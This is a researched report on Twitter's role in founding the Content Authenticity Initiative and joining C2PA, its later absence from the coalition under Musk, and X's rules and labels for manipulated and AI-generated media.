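# Twitter and the Content Authenticity Initiative: founding role, disappearance from the coalition, and X's later rules on synthetic media

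## November 2019: what Twitter, Adobe and The New York Times announced

On 4 November 2019, at its Adobe MAX conference in Los Angeles, Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with The New York Times Company and Twitter, which became X in July 2023. The three companies wanted an industry standard for securely attaching to a picture or video a record of who made it and how others had changed it. They called this content attribution, but it is now usually called provenance.

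Press accounts often confuse the CAI with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a later standards body with a similar name and many of the same members. The CAI is an Adobe-led community that promotes provenance and publishes free software tools for it, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards council. C2PA writes the technical specification. Its founders in February 2021 were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic (C2PA, 2022). Twitter co-founded the CAI, joined C2PA in May 2021, and later disappeared from C2PA's published lists.

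### What the companies promised

Most of the concrete work described in the joint press release was Adobe's. The company was building an opt-in system that would let creators and publishers attach attribution data to content they chose to share, and it showed a prototype in Photoshop at the conference (Adobe, 2019). The three companies' joint plan was to hold a summit with a larger group of technology and media firms "in the coming months". Engadget's *Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times team up* (2019) reported that the initiative would not officially start until then.

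They did hold the summit. Fifty-nine organizations came in January 2020, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI Symposium 2023* (2023). One participant, looking back in GetReal Security's *Today’s Fight Against Malicious Digital Media* (2025), remembered a day-long meeting at Adobe's headquarters in San Jose that The New York Times Company and Twitter co-sponsored. It ended with a roadmap that included cryptographically signed metadata and robust watermarks. (Metadata is information about a file that travels inside the file.)

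In November 2019, Adobe had not chosen a mechanism and wanted its partners to have a say in it, as Axios' *Adobe, Twitter, NYT launch effort to fight deepfakes* (2019) reported on the day of the announcement. The press release sets no deadline for the standard or for its adoption. Neither the release nor Adobe's accompanying blog post commits Twitter to showing provenance data to its users or to leaving that data intact in the files they upload. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) says the framework would be open so that "any company may implement it" in its products. Adobe counted adoption of the framework as part of success but did not say who was responsible for it. The closest it came to describing a shared duty was writing that the partners "will work together" to improve consumers' media literacy.

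On stage, Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief product officer, made the bolder claim that the standard would let attribution "accompany that piece of content across different platforms, posts and stories", as quoted in PhotoShelter's *Adobe Wants to Help Authenticate Your Photos. What Should Photographers Think?* (2019). Attribution can only do that if platforms carry it, so the audience could reasonably have expected Twitter, the only platform among the founders, to do so. But Belsky was an Adobe executive describing the standard's purpose, and Twitter did not put its name to his statement.

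Del Harvey, Twitter's vice president of global trust and safety, gave the company's four-sentence statement. The first sentence describes Twitter's mission of serving "global public conversation". In the second, Harvey says Twitter is excited to work with the other two companies "to find new and innovative ways to support our existing efforts". The last two are about everyone's role in information quality and media literacy, and about the value of collaboration. Only the second sentence describes anything Twitter would do, and Twitter could have done that by sending people to meetings. The statement does not contain the words "attribution" or "standard", whereas Marc Lavallee, head of research and development at The New York Times Company, spoke in the same release of "open standards and protocols".

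The November 2019 announcement contains no specific promise by Twitter. It would be unfair to read much evasion into this, since quotations in joint press releases are usually bland, and Harvey could hardly have promised to display a format that nobody had yet designed.

### Why they acted then

Neither the press release nor Adobe's blog post contains the word "deepfake", the common name for realistic images, audio or video fabricated with AI. But Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, told Axios that the answer to "the problem of deepfakes" was transparency. Rao said people would be able to choose well if they were given information about whom and what to trust.

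In slides from October 2020, Adobe (2020) explained the pressure of 2019 with a cruder fake, a May 2019 video doctored to make the American politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk, which Facebook refused to take down. Adobe called it a "cheapfake", meaning a fake that needs only ordinary editing. The company said it did not rely on software that spots fakes because entries in a public contest, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, had reached about 65% accuracy, and any improvement would set off an arms race. Rao made the same argument to Fortune (2020), saying that forgers keep finding ways past the best detectors. Provenance avoids that race because honest makers identify their own work, so forgers have only the signature to defeat.

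Earlier in 2019, The New York Times Company's research team had started the News Provenance Project because photographs are easy to manipulate and then circulate "with few brakes applied from social platforms", as it wrote in a launch notice excerpted by infoDOCKET. The team was also concerned about genuine photographs, since an old one can be used to support a false story about current events. PBS described a prototype from the project that would counter this by showing a photograph's age, location and original publisher.

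Twitter had its own reasons to take part, having said two weeks before the announcement that it would write a policy on deepfakes and ask the public for comments (Euronews, 2019). It published the draft on 11 November, according to Engadget's *Twitter reveals how it plans to address deepfakes* (2019). The "existing efforts" Harvey mentioned probably included that policy.

The project also had a commercial, or at least professional, motive, because photographers and artists lose credit when their pictures circulate without a name. In *Adobe and Twitter are designing a system for permanently attaching artists’ names*, The Verge's Adi Robertson thought credit was the more obvious use of the system. PhotoShelter, a company blog for photographers, complained that Adobe had not made clear whether attribution or authenticity mattered most. The two aims need much the same technology, but artists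 want a platform to keep their names with their pictures, while readers of breaking news want to know, as they scroll, whether a picture is what the post claims.

### One photograph, from the camera to Twitter

The founders had no finished format in 2019, so their aim is easiest to see in the one C2PA later wrote. Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded street, edits the picture in Photoshop and sends it to a newspaper, which publishes it and posts it on Twitter. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *New York Times R&D Team Launches a Pragmatic Use Case* describes a prototype of every step up to publication, which The New York Times research team built in 2021 with a test device from Qualcomm and Truepic, a prerelease version of Photoshop and the Times's publishing system.

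When the camera takes a picture, it records statements about it, such as the time, the place and the device, which C2PA calls assertions. It also computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short string of characters that comes out different if the image is changed at all. The camera combines the assertions and the hash into what C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls a claim, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The whole signed record is called a Content Credential and is normally stored inside the image file.

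Next the photojournalist crops and brightens the picture. The edited image no longer matches the camera's hash, and the camera's signature doesn't cover the new version, so Photoshop has to start a new record. It checks the camera's credential as it imports the picture, stores it as the credential of an "ingredient", lists the crop and the brightening, computes a hash of the edited image and signs the result with its own key. The finished file does not usually contain the original, uncropped image, so a reader cannot recompute the camera's hash and has to trust Photoshop's check of the camera's signature. According to the C2PA explainer, the reader sees a note that the ingredient was valid when the software added it.

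The newspaper's publishing system adds another signed record when it puts the photograph online. The core specification covers tools and actions but not the identity of people or organizations, so the newspaper's name comes from an extension, a statement the newspaper signs with its own certificate. A publisher may also remove earlier records on purpose, because the exact time and place of capture can endanger a source. Tools for redacting single entries are still rare, so IPTC currently advises news organizations to strip every earlier record and sign the file again, which leaves readers with the newspaper's record but none from the camera.

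If the signature is valid and the signer is on a list of trusted signers, somebody who sees the flood picture on Twitter can tell that the file has not changed since that signer signed it, and that the attached history is the one the signer attached. This is useful but quite narrow, because a camera will sign a staged scene as readily as a real one. The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that writes no credentials, the crop goes unrecorded, and whoever signs next implicitly vouches for it. C2PA says explicitly that provenance alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

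The record helps most with misattribution. If a stranger reposts the flood picture three years later as a picture of a current flood, the image is genuine and its signature is valid, but the date in the credential contradicts the post. Readers will notice only if they can see the date.

### Why a social platform mattered

Attribution data embedded in a picture very likely would not have survived being uploaded to Twitter in 2019. Many platforms delete embedded metadata when they process uploaded pictures, a practice known as metadata stripping. An IPTC survey had already found Twitter among the large networks that did this, according to infoDOCKET's *Facebook, Twitter Called Out for Deleting Photo Metadata* (2013). IPTC tested again in spring 2019, about half a year before Twitter helped announce the attribution standard. For IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019),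 members uploaded images with known metadata, looked at what each site displayed, then saved the images back where they could and checked what was left. The technology newsletter Hacklines (2022) listed Twitter, Facebook and Instagram among the sites that failed to keep the caption, the creator's name, the copyright notice and the credit line.

The camera, Photoshop and the newspaper have each signed the flood photograph correctly, but stripping leaves the copy on Twitter with none of their signatures. That copy looks the same as a picture that never had a credential. Because most genuine pictures never had one, a reader cannot infer anything from a missing credential.

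Leaving the metadata alone would not have fully solved this either. If a platform serves a resized copy, the image has changed and the newspaper's hash no longer matches. To keep the chain intact, the platform has to check the credential on upload and then sign its own version. It can also check the credential and only show the result, as LinkedIn does today by putting a small "cr" pin on images with valid credentials. But IPTC found that LinkedIn strips the data from the image it displays, so a reader who saves the image cannot verify anything independently.

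Engineers have since built a partial fix for stripping. A publisher can put an invisible watermark in the image, or store a fingerprint of it in a database, and use either to recover the lost credential. These methods sometimes miss a match or report a false one. They also require someone to look up the credential, and if the platform doesn't do it, a person scrolling through a feed is unlikely to.

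Adobe made the editing software, and The New York Times Company published the pictures. Readers on the newspaper's own site already know whose photograph they are seeing, but according to the newspaper's researchers, excerpted in beSpacific's *Can Publishers Use Metadata to Regain the Public’s Trust in Visual Journalism?*, the information in a caption is lost once a photo leaves the publisher's own sites and apps. Twitter was the only one of the three founders that ran a platform where this happens, which helps explain the choice of founders.

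PhotoShelter called Twitter's support "non-trivial" but expected the initiative to fail unless Facebook, Instagram and others gave similar backing, and it argued that false pictures would spread even if they were labeled. Kaveh Waddell of Axios said that proof of a story's source does not help a reader who distrusts that source, and he worried that publishers without the means to verify their work would become an "information underclass". Robertson noted that Adobe had not described precisely how it would stop people from copying a picture without its tag. Belsky said that the summit would settle some of the technical details.

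## 2020 to early 2022: Twitter's work on the standard and its own labels

Twitter helped write the provenance standard between 2020 and early 2022, but that work apparently never reached users. Separately, it began labeling misleading pictures and videos under its own rule in March 2020.

### The 2020 white paper

The CAI published its first technical design in August 2020, in a white paper by Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues, *The Content Authenticity Initiative*. C2PA (2021) described Twitter as a co-author of the paper when the company joined C2PA. Andy Parsons, the Adobe director who ran the CAI, also described Twitter as a co-author, writing of "essential co-authors" in *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee*.

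In *CAI Achieves Milestone*, the post that launched the paper, Parsons listed eleven authors, none of whom worked for Twitter, and eleven contributors, including Twitter's Fabiana Meira Pires De Azevedo. Adobe and The New York Times Company each had at least one author, so Twitter was the only one of the CAI's three founders without one. Twitter is therefore accurately described as a contributor to the paper, although credits don't measure how much work anyone did, and Azevedo may have done a lot.

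The design depended heavily on social platforms. In one example, a newspaper posts an article with a news photograph, and the platform compresses and crops the photograph. The provenance data survives, and the platform's software adds both changes to the record. Readers can then look up who took the picture, when, and for which publication, even after strangers have reposted it without the article. In another example, a reader clicks an icon on a post to see a preview with thumbnails, the author's name and the date, plus a link to a website that holds the full record.

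Rosenthol and colleagues worried that readers would take such an icon to mean that the content was true. They wanted it to indicate only that the data was present and verified, and wanted platforms to clearly flag any file that did not match its data. They also named Twitter as a company that might sign records for its users, since managing a private key is too complicated for most people.

Twitter also appears in a human rights example, in which an activist films an abuse on a phone and posts the video on WhatsApp or Twitter. A human rights organization finds it there, reads details such as the time and place from the record, and then tries to reach the source. The organization can read those details only if the platform has left the record in the file.

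WITNESS, a human rights group whose program director, Sam Gregory, co-wrote the paper, assessed the system in *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020). It liked that people did not have to attach an identity to their footage, and that they could redact a location or blur a face without losing the rest of the record. But nobody had yet decided who would govern the list of trusted signers. WITNESS also wanted outsiders to be able to audit the tools, in case governments or platforms used them to suppress speech or collect data, but the design did not provide for audits.

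The paper was a design, and it set no date by which Twitter or any other platform would have to build its part.

### From the CAI to C2PA

Adobe built the first working feature, an attribution tool that it previewed in October 2020 in Photoshop and in Behance, its portfolio site for artists. Adobe's *The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance* names Twitter only as one of many collaborators. On 8 December, the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) held an online event to present the first photographs to carry a record from capture through editing to publication. According to the CAI's *Restoring Trust in the Age of (Dis)Information* (2020), that system came from Adobe, Qualcomm and Truepic.

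Azevedo, Twitter's product manager for misleading information, spoke on a panel at the same event. The CAI's summary has only one sentence on Azevedo's remarks, about the "public trust and safety aspect of protecting information as it's shared", so it is unclear whether Azevedo discussed any plans for Twitter itself.

On 13 May 2021 Twitter joined C2PA's steering committee, the group of companies that directs it. C2PA said Twitter would contribute expertise so that the standard could work "at social media scale" and be as easy as possible for consumers to use. Yoel Roth, Twitter's global head of site integrity, said the company was excited to help develop standards that would "empower people to better assess the origin and authenticity" of what they see online. Roth's statement was more specific than Del Harvey's in 2019, but he did not say that Twitter would use the standards.

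Others seem to have hoped for more. C2PA's chair, Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, expected Twitter's experience to help confirm that the system would work worldwide. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI responsibly, had urged social platforms to start "rigorously field-testing different approaches" to provenance. Parsons quoted her and wrote that Twitter's arrival would further this work. The New York Times, Twitter's fellow founder, was already testing. PetaPixel's *Twitter Joins Coalition of Media/Tech Companies Combating Fake News* (2021) noted that the newspaper had rolled out its prototype earlier that month.

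C2PA published a draft specification in September 2021, after eight months of work. Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) credits dozens of people, including contributors from Twitter and the six other steering committee companies. C2PA released version 1.0 on 26 January 2022. In its announcement, C2PA (2022) described the standard as opt-in, so a seat on the committee did not oblige Twitter to adopt it.

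The same announcement carries statements from five of the seven steering committee companies. I would not make much of Twitter's absence, because Arm's statement is also missing and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Milestones in digital content provenance* still listed Twitter that day among the companies leading C2PA.

According to Truepic, Todd O'Boyle, a senior manager of public policy at Twitter, joined a launch-event panel on visual deception and what provenance could do about it. Staff from Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic answered the questions about the specification.

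The Twitter employees named in these announcements worked on misinformation, site integrity and public policy. The announcements do not identify any of them as working on the systems that process uploaded pictures, which Twitter would have had to change. Adobe did not name the people who drafted the specification, so engineers who worked on those systems may still have taken part.

### Twitter's rule on synthetic and manipulated media

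When version 1.0 came out, Twitter had been labeling manipulated media for almost two years. It announced its synthetic and manipulated media policy on 4 February 2020 and began applying labels on 5 March. *Twitter will label, remove ‘deepfake’ videos under new policy* (Wagner, 2020) reported that the policy covered deepfakes as well as pictures and videos "substantially edited" by other means.

Roth and Achuthan, who presented the policy on Twitter's blog, wrote that the company would consider whether someone had fabricated the media or edited it in a way that fundamentally changed its composition, sequence, timing or framing. It would also consider how the user had shared the media, whether the post could confuse people about what the media was or where it came from, and whether the post was likely to cause serious harm, such as violence, stalking or voter suppression.

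If Twitter concluded that a post contained significantly and deceptively altered media, it could label the post, warn people before they retweeted or liked it, show it to fewer people, or add an explanation. It expected to do all four in most cases. It could remove a post that was likely to cause harm.

This preference for labels matched the feedback on the draft policy, which drew more than 6,500 responses. Nearly nine in ten people found warning labels acceptable, but only 55% of those surveyed in the United States would have accepted removing all misleading altered media. Opponents of removal cited free expression. People who answer a company's call for comments are probably not typical of its users, so the exact percentages may not hold for users as a whole.

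The policy relied on Twitter's judgment about a post and did not require signed data in the file. When deciding whether a user had shared media deceptively, staff could consider "metadata associated with the media", along with the text of the post, the user's profile and any linked websites. A Content Credential would have been useful evidence for that decision. Parsons complained in 2020 that most files appeared online without intact attribution, so moderators had to "reconstruct the provenance and context of content through imperfect methods". Even with a complete record, Twitter would still have had to judge whether a post was likely to lead to violence.

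Twitter used the label within days. On 7 March 2020, White House social media director Dan Scavino posted a clip of a speech by presidential candidate Joe Biden, cut so that Biden seemed to support President Trump's re-election. Trump retweeted it. In the full speech, Biden had stumbled while calling for Democratic unity, according to Sherman's PolitiFact fact-check, *Video shared by Trump omits full context of Biden’s comments* (2020). Twitter labeled the post "manipulated media", and Axios believed this was the label's first use (*Twitter labels Biden clip retweeted by Trump as "manipulated media"*, 2020).

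The video already had at least 5 million views when Twitter labeled it, according to Scripps News' *Twitter Applies 'Manipulated Media' Tag To Video Of Joe Biden*, and Sherman noted that people could still watch it on Twitter without the warning.

Content Credentials would probably have done no better with this clip. Whoever made the cut had no reason to record it, so viewers would have seen a video without a credential, like almost every other video on Twitter. Rosenthol and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious user can strip a file's provenance data and sign the file as its originator. They suggested combining provenance with software that finds similar files, which might have led viewers to the full speech.

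### No sign of a provenance feature

Twitter probably never showed provenance data to its users, or preserved it for them, before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. The announcements of working software described above credit Adobe, Qualcomm, Truepic and The New York Times, and none mentions a Twitter pilot. Twitter could have run an internal test without announcing it, and Roth or other former employees may have discussed one in interviews. On the public evidence, though, Twitter's later departure ended its participation in the standard, but users lost no working feature.

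The strongest evidence that Twitter never publicly launched support for the standard comes from the CAI. When TikTok joined the CAI and the C2PA, apparently in 2024, the CAI's *A step closer to social media consumers* called it "the first major social media platform to support the open C2PA standard". The CAI had praised Twitter warmly in 2021 and would hardly have overlooked a public launch by one of its founders.

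Twitter's handling of uploads is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In December 2019, five weeks after the CAI announcement, Twitter stopped recompressing JPEGs that people uploaded through its website. This removed one obstacle to keeping a signed picture intact, at least for the full-size version. But PetaPixel's *Twitter Will No Longer Ruin Your JPEGs* (2019) reported that Nolan O'Brien, the engineer who announced the change, said Twitter would still discard EXIF data, the ordinary metadata that cameras write. EXIF is separate from Content Credentials, which did not exist yet, so this does not establish how Twitter later treated signed files.

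In an October 2021 thread on Adobe's forum, *Content Credentials and Social Media*, Rob Art Illustration (2021) reported that credentials disappeared after an upload to social media, especially to Facebook. An Adobe employee blamed metadata stripping, without naming Twitter, and said Adobe planned to store credentials in the cloud so that it could reattach them.

Twitter also had little time to build on the finished standard. Musk bought the company about nine months after version 1.0 came out, and in January 2022 the Content Authenticity Initiative had not yet released its free code for displaying credentials in a web browser, which it promised "in the coming months". TikTok, the first large platform to adopt the standard, took about two years longer.

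## October 2022 to 2026: how Twitter's participation ended

Twitter was on C2PA's steering committee in March 2022 and had probably left it by June 2023. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company on 27 October 2022, and The Verge later reported that Twitter withdrew after the purchase. That is probably right, but neither Twitter nor C2PA seems to have announced a departure, and the evidence is mostly that the company no longer appears in later lists.

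### The steering committee lists

The last known list that includes Twitter dates from 16 March 2022, when Sony joined the committee. C2PA's *Industry Leaders Advancing Digital Media Transparency and Global Adoption of Content Provenance* (2022) names C2PA's six founders, "as well as Twitter". On 5 June 2023, when the advertising group Publicis joined, C2PA (2023) named Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Sony and Truepic, but not Twitter. On 8 February 2024, when announcing that Google was joining, C2PA (2024) named the same six and Publicis.

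Both later lists may be incomplete, because they begin with "including" and omit Arm, a founder.

The lists are probably complete, even though they use the word "includes". The March 2022 release used the same word and named every company then on the committee. In July 2026 IPTC wrote that the committee "currently includes" ten companies. TikTok joined later that month, according to C2PA (2026), and those eleven are exactly the steering members listed on C2PA's *Membership* page in November 2026. Arm has left the committee, since the same page lists it one tier down, among the general members. It could have moved after February 2024, but that would mean two releases in a row had omitted it while it was still on the committee.

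| Date | List | Twitter or X | Arm | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | C2PA release, Sony joins | on committee | on committee | on committee |
| June 2023 | C2PA release, Publicis joins | not named | not named | on committee |
| February 2024 | C2PA release, Google joins | not named | not named | on committee |
| July 2026 | IPTC's answers to common questions | not named | not named | not named |
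| November 2026 | C2PA's membership page | not on committee | general member | contributor member |

If the lists are complete, Twitter left the committee during a period of almost fifteen months that began seven months before Musk's purchase and ended seven months after it. The lists alone don't show whether the old management or Musk's gave up the seat. A dated copy of C2PA's membership page from late 2022 would probably show whether Twitter left before or after the purchase.

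C2PA's silence about Twitter's departure doesn't help to date it. In December 2024 C2PA's newsroom page still had the notice that Twitter had joined, but no notice that Twitter or Arm had left. Apart from a new icon, the page covered only new members and new versions of the specification. It was also out of date, because its latest item was Google's arrival in February, and Meta had joined the committee in September, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024). C2PA attracts members by publicizing who has joined, so it has little reason to announce departures.

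### Leaving the committee and leaving C2PA

A company can give up its seat on the committee and remain a member of C2PA. C2PA's introductory slides (2025) list three membership tiers. Steering members join by invitation and pay $27,000, general members apply and pay $5,000, and contributor membership is free and open to all. Steering membership includes a committee seat, since each steering member designates one participant under the membership agreement on the Linux Foundation's site.

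Companies move between membership tiers. Intel, another founder, was on the committee in February 2024 and is now a contributor, while TikTok was a general member before it moved up. Two of the six founders have therefore left the committee but stayed in C2PA, so Twitter's disappearance from the committee is weaker evidence of hostility. Twitter may also have stayed in C2PA at a lower tier for a while.

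By August 2024, X was apparently outside C2PA altogether. Jess Weatherbed wrote in The Verge's *This system can sort real pictures from AI fakes* that X "isn't a member of the C2PA initiative". She did not mention that Twitter had ever belonged, or give a date or reason for X's absence.

In another article for The Verge in February 2026, Weatherbed called Twitter a founder of C2PA and wrote that it "withdrew from the initiative after Musk purchased and renamed it to X". The website Digitpatrox republished the article as *If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop, we wouldn’t be drowning*.

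The first part of Weatherbed's claim is wrong, because C2PA's *Technology and media entities join forces to create standards group* (2021) does not list Twitter among the founders. Weatherbed was probably thinking of the CAI.

The second part is the only direct press account of a withdrawal, but it is imprecise about timing. Taken literally, the sentence puts the withdrawal after the renaming in July 2023. By then, C2PA had already published a committee list without Twitter. Twitter could have given up its seat first and its membership later, but Weatherbed more likely used the purchase and the renaming together to mean the Musk era.

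The article also does not say how Weatherbed knew that Twitter withdrew rather than letting its membership lapse. In 2026, Andy Parsons of Adobe told The Verge that X was not currently involved with C2PA and that it would be welcome, using the words "embrace X participating actively". Parsons is a good source for this because The Verge had identified him in 2024 as a member of C2PA's steering committee. But the article does not quote him on when Twitter left or whether it had told C2PA why.

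Someone searching for confirmation will find several pages that agree, but they all derive from the same sentence and add no independent support. AIChief, for example, published a reworded copy of the 2026 article that repeats both the claim that Twitter withdrew and the mistake about the founders.

X itself seems never to have commented publicly on leaving C2PA. Neither of Weatherbed's articles quotes a spokesperson for the company.

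One possible sign of a return is that C2PA's membership page listed an organization called "X" among several hundred contributor members in November 2026. The page gives only the name, so this could also be the research lab called X that is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. If it is the platform, it either joined after Parsons spoke to The Verge or held a free membership that he did not count as involvement. Contributor membership would be a much smaller role than the one Twitter had in 2021, and X would need an invitation to regain its old seat.

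IPTC notes that an organization can use C2PA technology without being a member, so X's products do not show whether it has rejoined. This includes the automatic AI labels that X was testing in November 2026, as reported by Hutchinson (2026) in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*.

### Twitter and the CAI

Less is known about how Twitter's membership in the CAI ended, or whether it formally did. Anyone can join the CAI for free, according to its *Membership* page, and the terms on that page do not mention renewal or expiry. A company could stop attending meetings and still be a member on paper years later.

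The Content Authenticity Initiative's public lists don't show whether this happened with Twitter. A September 2025 version of its *Our members* page reports over 4,000 members but features only some of them, so a company's absence from the page means little. The Online News Association's *Content Authenticity Initiative* page for its 2022 conference named ten of the more than 750 members at the time. Twitter was not among them, but neither was Adobe, which ran the initiative. All ten were news organizations or picture agencies, as one would expect at a conference for journalists.

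The description of who founded the CAI has changed. When the consulting firm Content Science joined in March 2021, it described the initiative as launched by Adobe in partnership with The New York Times Company and Twitter. In late 2024 Santiago Lyon, who leads the CAI's advocacy and education work, wrote in the CAI's *4,000 members* that the initiative was "Founded by Adobe in 2019". The members page uses the same wording.

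Adobe's shorter description of the CAI probably has more to do with Adobe's view of its own role than with X. The new wording omits The New York Times Company as well as Twitter, even though Lyon's post lists the newspaper among the news organizations working to implement Content Credentials. Adobe was also treating the initiative as its own well before Musk bought Twitter. In May 2021 its general counsel, Dana Rao, welcomed Twitter to C2PA as "a valuable contributor to Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative". The shorter description is still misleading for anyone trying to find out who announced the CAI in 2019.

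### Why Twitter may have left

The loss of staff is the best-supported explanation. By May 2023 Twitter had fired or laid off many of the employees who worked against misinformation and hate speech, according to *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Hendrix, 2023). Companies across the technology industry were cutting such teams, and Hendrix thought Twitter's cuts were perhaps the most severe. Most of the people who had represented Twitter in the provenance work had jobs countering misinformation and hate speech. Yoel Roth, who spoke for Twitter when it joined C2PA, resigned about two weeks after Musk's purchase.

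To keep a seat on a standards committee, a company needs people to attend the meetings, read the drafts and justify the fee each time it is due. If those people leave, the membership can lapse without anyone deciding to end it, which would also explain why nobody announced anything. This is an inference, because none of the former employees involved seems to have said publicly what happened to the seat.

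Cost is a weaker explanation. The steering fee was $27,000 in 2025 and may have been different in 2022. That is small for a company of Twitter's size, even with the Linux Foundation membership that C2PA's members pay for separately. A new owner looking for savings could still have cancelled it along with many other small bills. But a company that objected only to the fee could have moved to the free tier, as Intel did at some point after February 2024. The Verge reported that X was not a member in August 2024, which suggests that it had not done so. The larger expense would have been staff time, which is part of the explanation based on layoffs.

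A change of policy is more plausible, because Twitter left another voluntary arrangement at about the same time. It had signed the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, together with Facebook, Google and others. Signatories promised, among other things, to cut off advertising money for disinformation, to help users recognize it and to cooperate with researchers and fact-checkers. In February 2023 Twitter was the only major platform that failed to file a complete report on what it had done under the code. In late May the European commissioner Thierry Breton announced that Twitter had left. About ten days later, C2PA published the first known committee list that omitted Twitter.

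The two arrangements placed very different demands on Twitter, although the timing suggests a link. The code required regular reports and touched on how Twitter moderated and made money from content, which Musk wanted to change. C2PA's standard was optional, so if Musk's team disliked it, they could have ignored it and kept Twitter's seat.

The European episode is more useful for showing how the company handled such departures. Twitter neglected the code for months before leaving, and the public learned of the exit from Breton, a European official. When Hendrix emailed the company to confirm it, he received a poop emoji, by then its usual reply to the press. A reporter asking about C2PA in the same period would probably not have learned much more, and C2PA had no one like Breton, who had a political reason to announce the departure.

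Musk's comments suggest inattention more than opposition. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a year after the purchase, Parsons pitched the provenance standard to him in person. "That sounds like a good idea, we should probably do it," Musk replied, as quoted by The Verge, adding that "some way of authenticating would be good".

Musk responded at the summit as if the idea were new to him, although Twitter had helped launch the CAI four years earlier and had sat on the committee that approved the standard. Quite possibly nobody had told him about Twitter's involvement. His response suggests that he had not pulled the company out on principle, but a single remark is weak evidence of what he thought, and he may only have been polite. The Verge took the remark as a sign that he was willing to back the standard, but in the same article, nine months after the summit, it reported that X was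 still not a member.

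## 2023 to November 2026: X's rules and labels for synthetic media

Since Musk's purchase, the platform has mostly relied on its users to identify fake pictures and videos. X began labeling AI images automatically only in March 2026. It probably does so partly by reading C2PA metadata, although it is not a member of the coalition.

| Date | Measure | Trigger | Detection | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
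| May 2023 | Community Notes on images | A user writes a note about a picture | User ratings, then image matching | Note under the post and its copies | Live |
| October 2023 | No ad revenue for corrected posts | A note corrects the post | Community Notes | Author earns nothing from that post | Live by December 2023 |
| April 2025 (current text) | Rule on inauthentic media | Deceptive media that may cause confusion or harm | X's own technology, outside reports | Reduced reach, deletion, suspension | In force |
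| 28 January 2026 | "Manipulated media" warning | Fake or edited visuals meant to trick people | Unexplained | Label | Announced as live, extent unclear |
| March 2026 | "Made with AI" label | Author's choice, or X detects AI | Author, metadata and perhaps other signals | Label | Live |
| 3 March 2026 | Revenue rule for war videos | Undisclosed AI video of an armed conflict | Notes, metadata, other signals | 90 days without revenue sharing, permanent on repeat | Announced as effective at once |
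| November 2026 | More detailed AI labels | X flags a post as AI-made | Automated | Label with reasons | Test |

### Community Notes on pictures

Community Notes shows a correction under a post only if users who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. In May 2023 Twitter extended the system to pictures, days after an account with a paid blue check spread a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) used the notes to track synthetic media on the platform and found a first spike in March 2023, after the release of version 5 of the image generator Midjourney. Most of what they found was neither political nor malicious, although their method can only count pictures that users chose to annotate.

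A contributor could now mark a note as "about the image", and Twitter's software would attach the note to every other post in which it recognized the same picture. According to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, the feature at first covered only posts with a single image, and only contributors with a good record could use it. Twitter set the software to miss some copies rather than put a note on the wrong picture.

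Unlike embedded credentials, image matching still works after a platform has stripped the metadata. But someone first has to spot the fake and write a note, and enough other people have to agree with it.

The Israel-Hamas war tested the system that autumn. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center collected 2,000 posts from the war's first month in which verified accounts repeated claims that independent fact-checkers had found misleading. About 80% of the posts had no note, and more than 80 of the 200-plus claims never got a note on any of the posts. Notes typically took hours to appear, with a median of just over five hours in early November. X also matched notes to copies of the same image inconsistently. Notes on an AI-generated image of a man with five children in rubble appeared thousands of times across X, but on only 7 of the 22 posts of the image in the sample.

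Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, replied that the sample was a small part of what the 1,500 visible notes on the war covered, and that many users deleted their posts after getting a note. The second point is fair, since deleted posts may have dropped out of the sample and made the system look worse than it was. The sample also contains only verified accounts, so 80% is not a rate for X as a whole. Coleman also argued that users may have taken AI images for art, but this explains little, because AI images made up only about 7% of the posts without a note, and none of the posts with AI images disclosed that AI had made them.

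Much of the false material was real footage with a false description. One video of a grieving boy, supposedly in Gaza, was at least nine years old and came from Syria. Another clip, supposedly of an Israeli air defense system, came from a video game.

On 29 October 2023 X also stopped sharing advertising revenue with verified accounts for any post that a note had corrected. Coleman confirmed that the change had taken effect but gave no details.

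### The written rule

X still has a version of the policy on synthetic and manipulated media that Twitter introduced in 2020. X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans manipulated or out-of-context media that may cause "widespread confusion on public issues", affect public safety or cause serious harm. The ban covers genuine pictures with a false date or place as well as fabricated ones. X says it may use its own technology or reports from outside partners to identify such media, and that it might not act if it cannot identify them reliably. Penalties range from reducing a post's reach or deleting it to suspending the account.

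That list does not include labels. Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) said the company "may label" such posts. The omission is odd because X's *California Terms of Service Report* says the company merged the old policy into the new one "without removing or changing any current policy language". X may have dropped the sentence on labels before the merger or edited the new policy afterwards. The omission probably has little practical effect, because X's general rules page still says the company may label such posts.

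X's enforcement looked weak in 2023. ProPublica identified 40 accounts with more than 100,000 followers that had each posted debunked material at least three times in the first month of the war. X appeared to have acted against only seven of them. It had also suspended about 50 smaller accounts, but it was unclear whether this was for misleading media or for another reason, such as bot-like behavior.

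### The 2024 elections accord

X signed the technology companies' accord on deceptive AI in elections. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports that eight companies announced the accord in Munich on 16 February 2024 and that twelve others, including X, joined them. The number of signatories later grew to 27.

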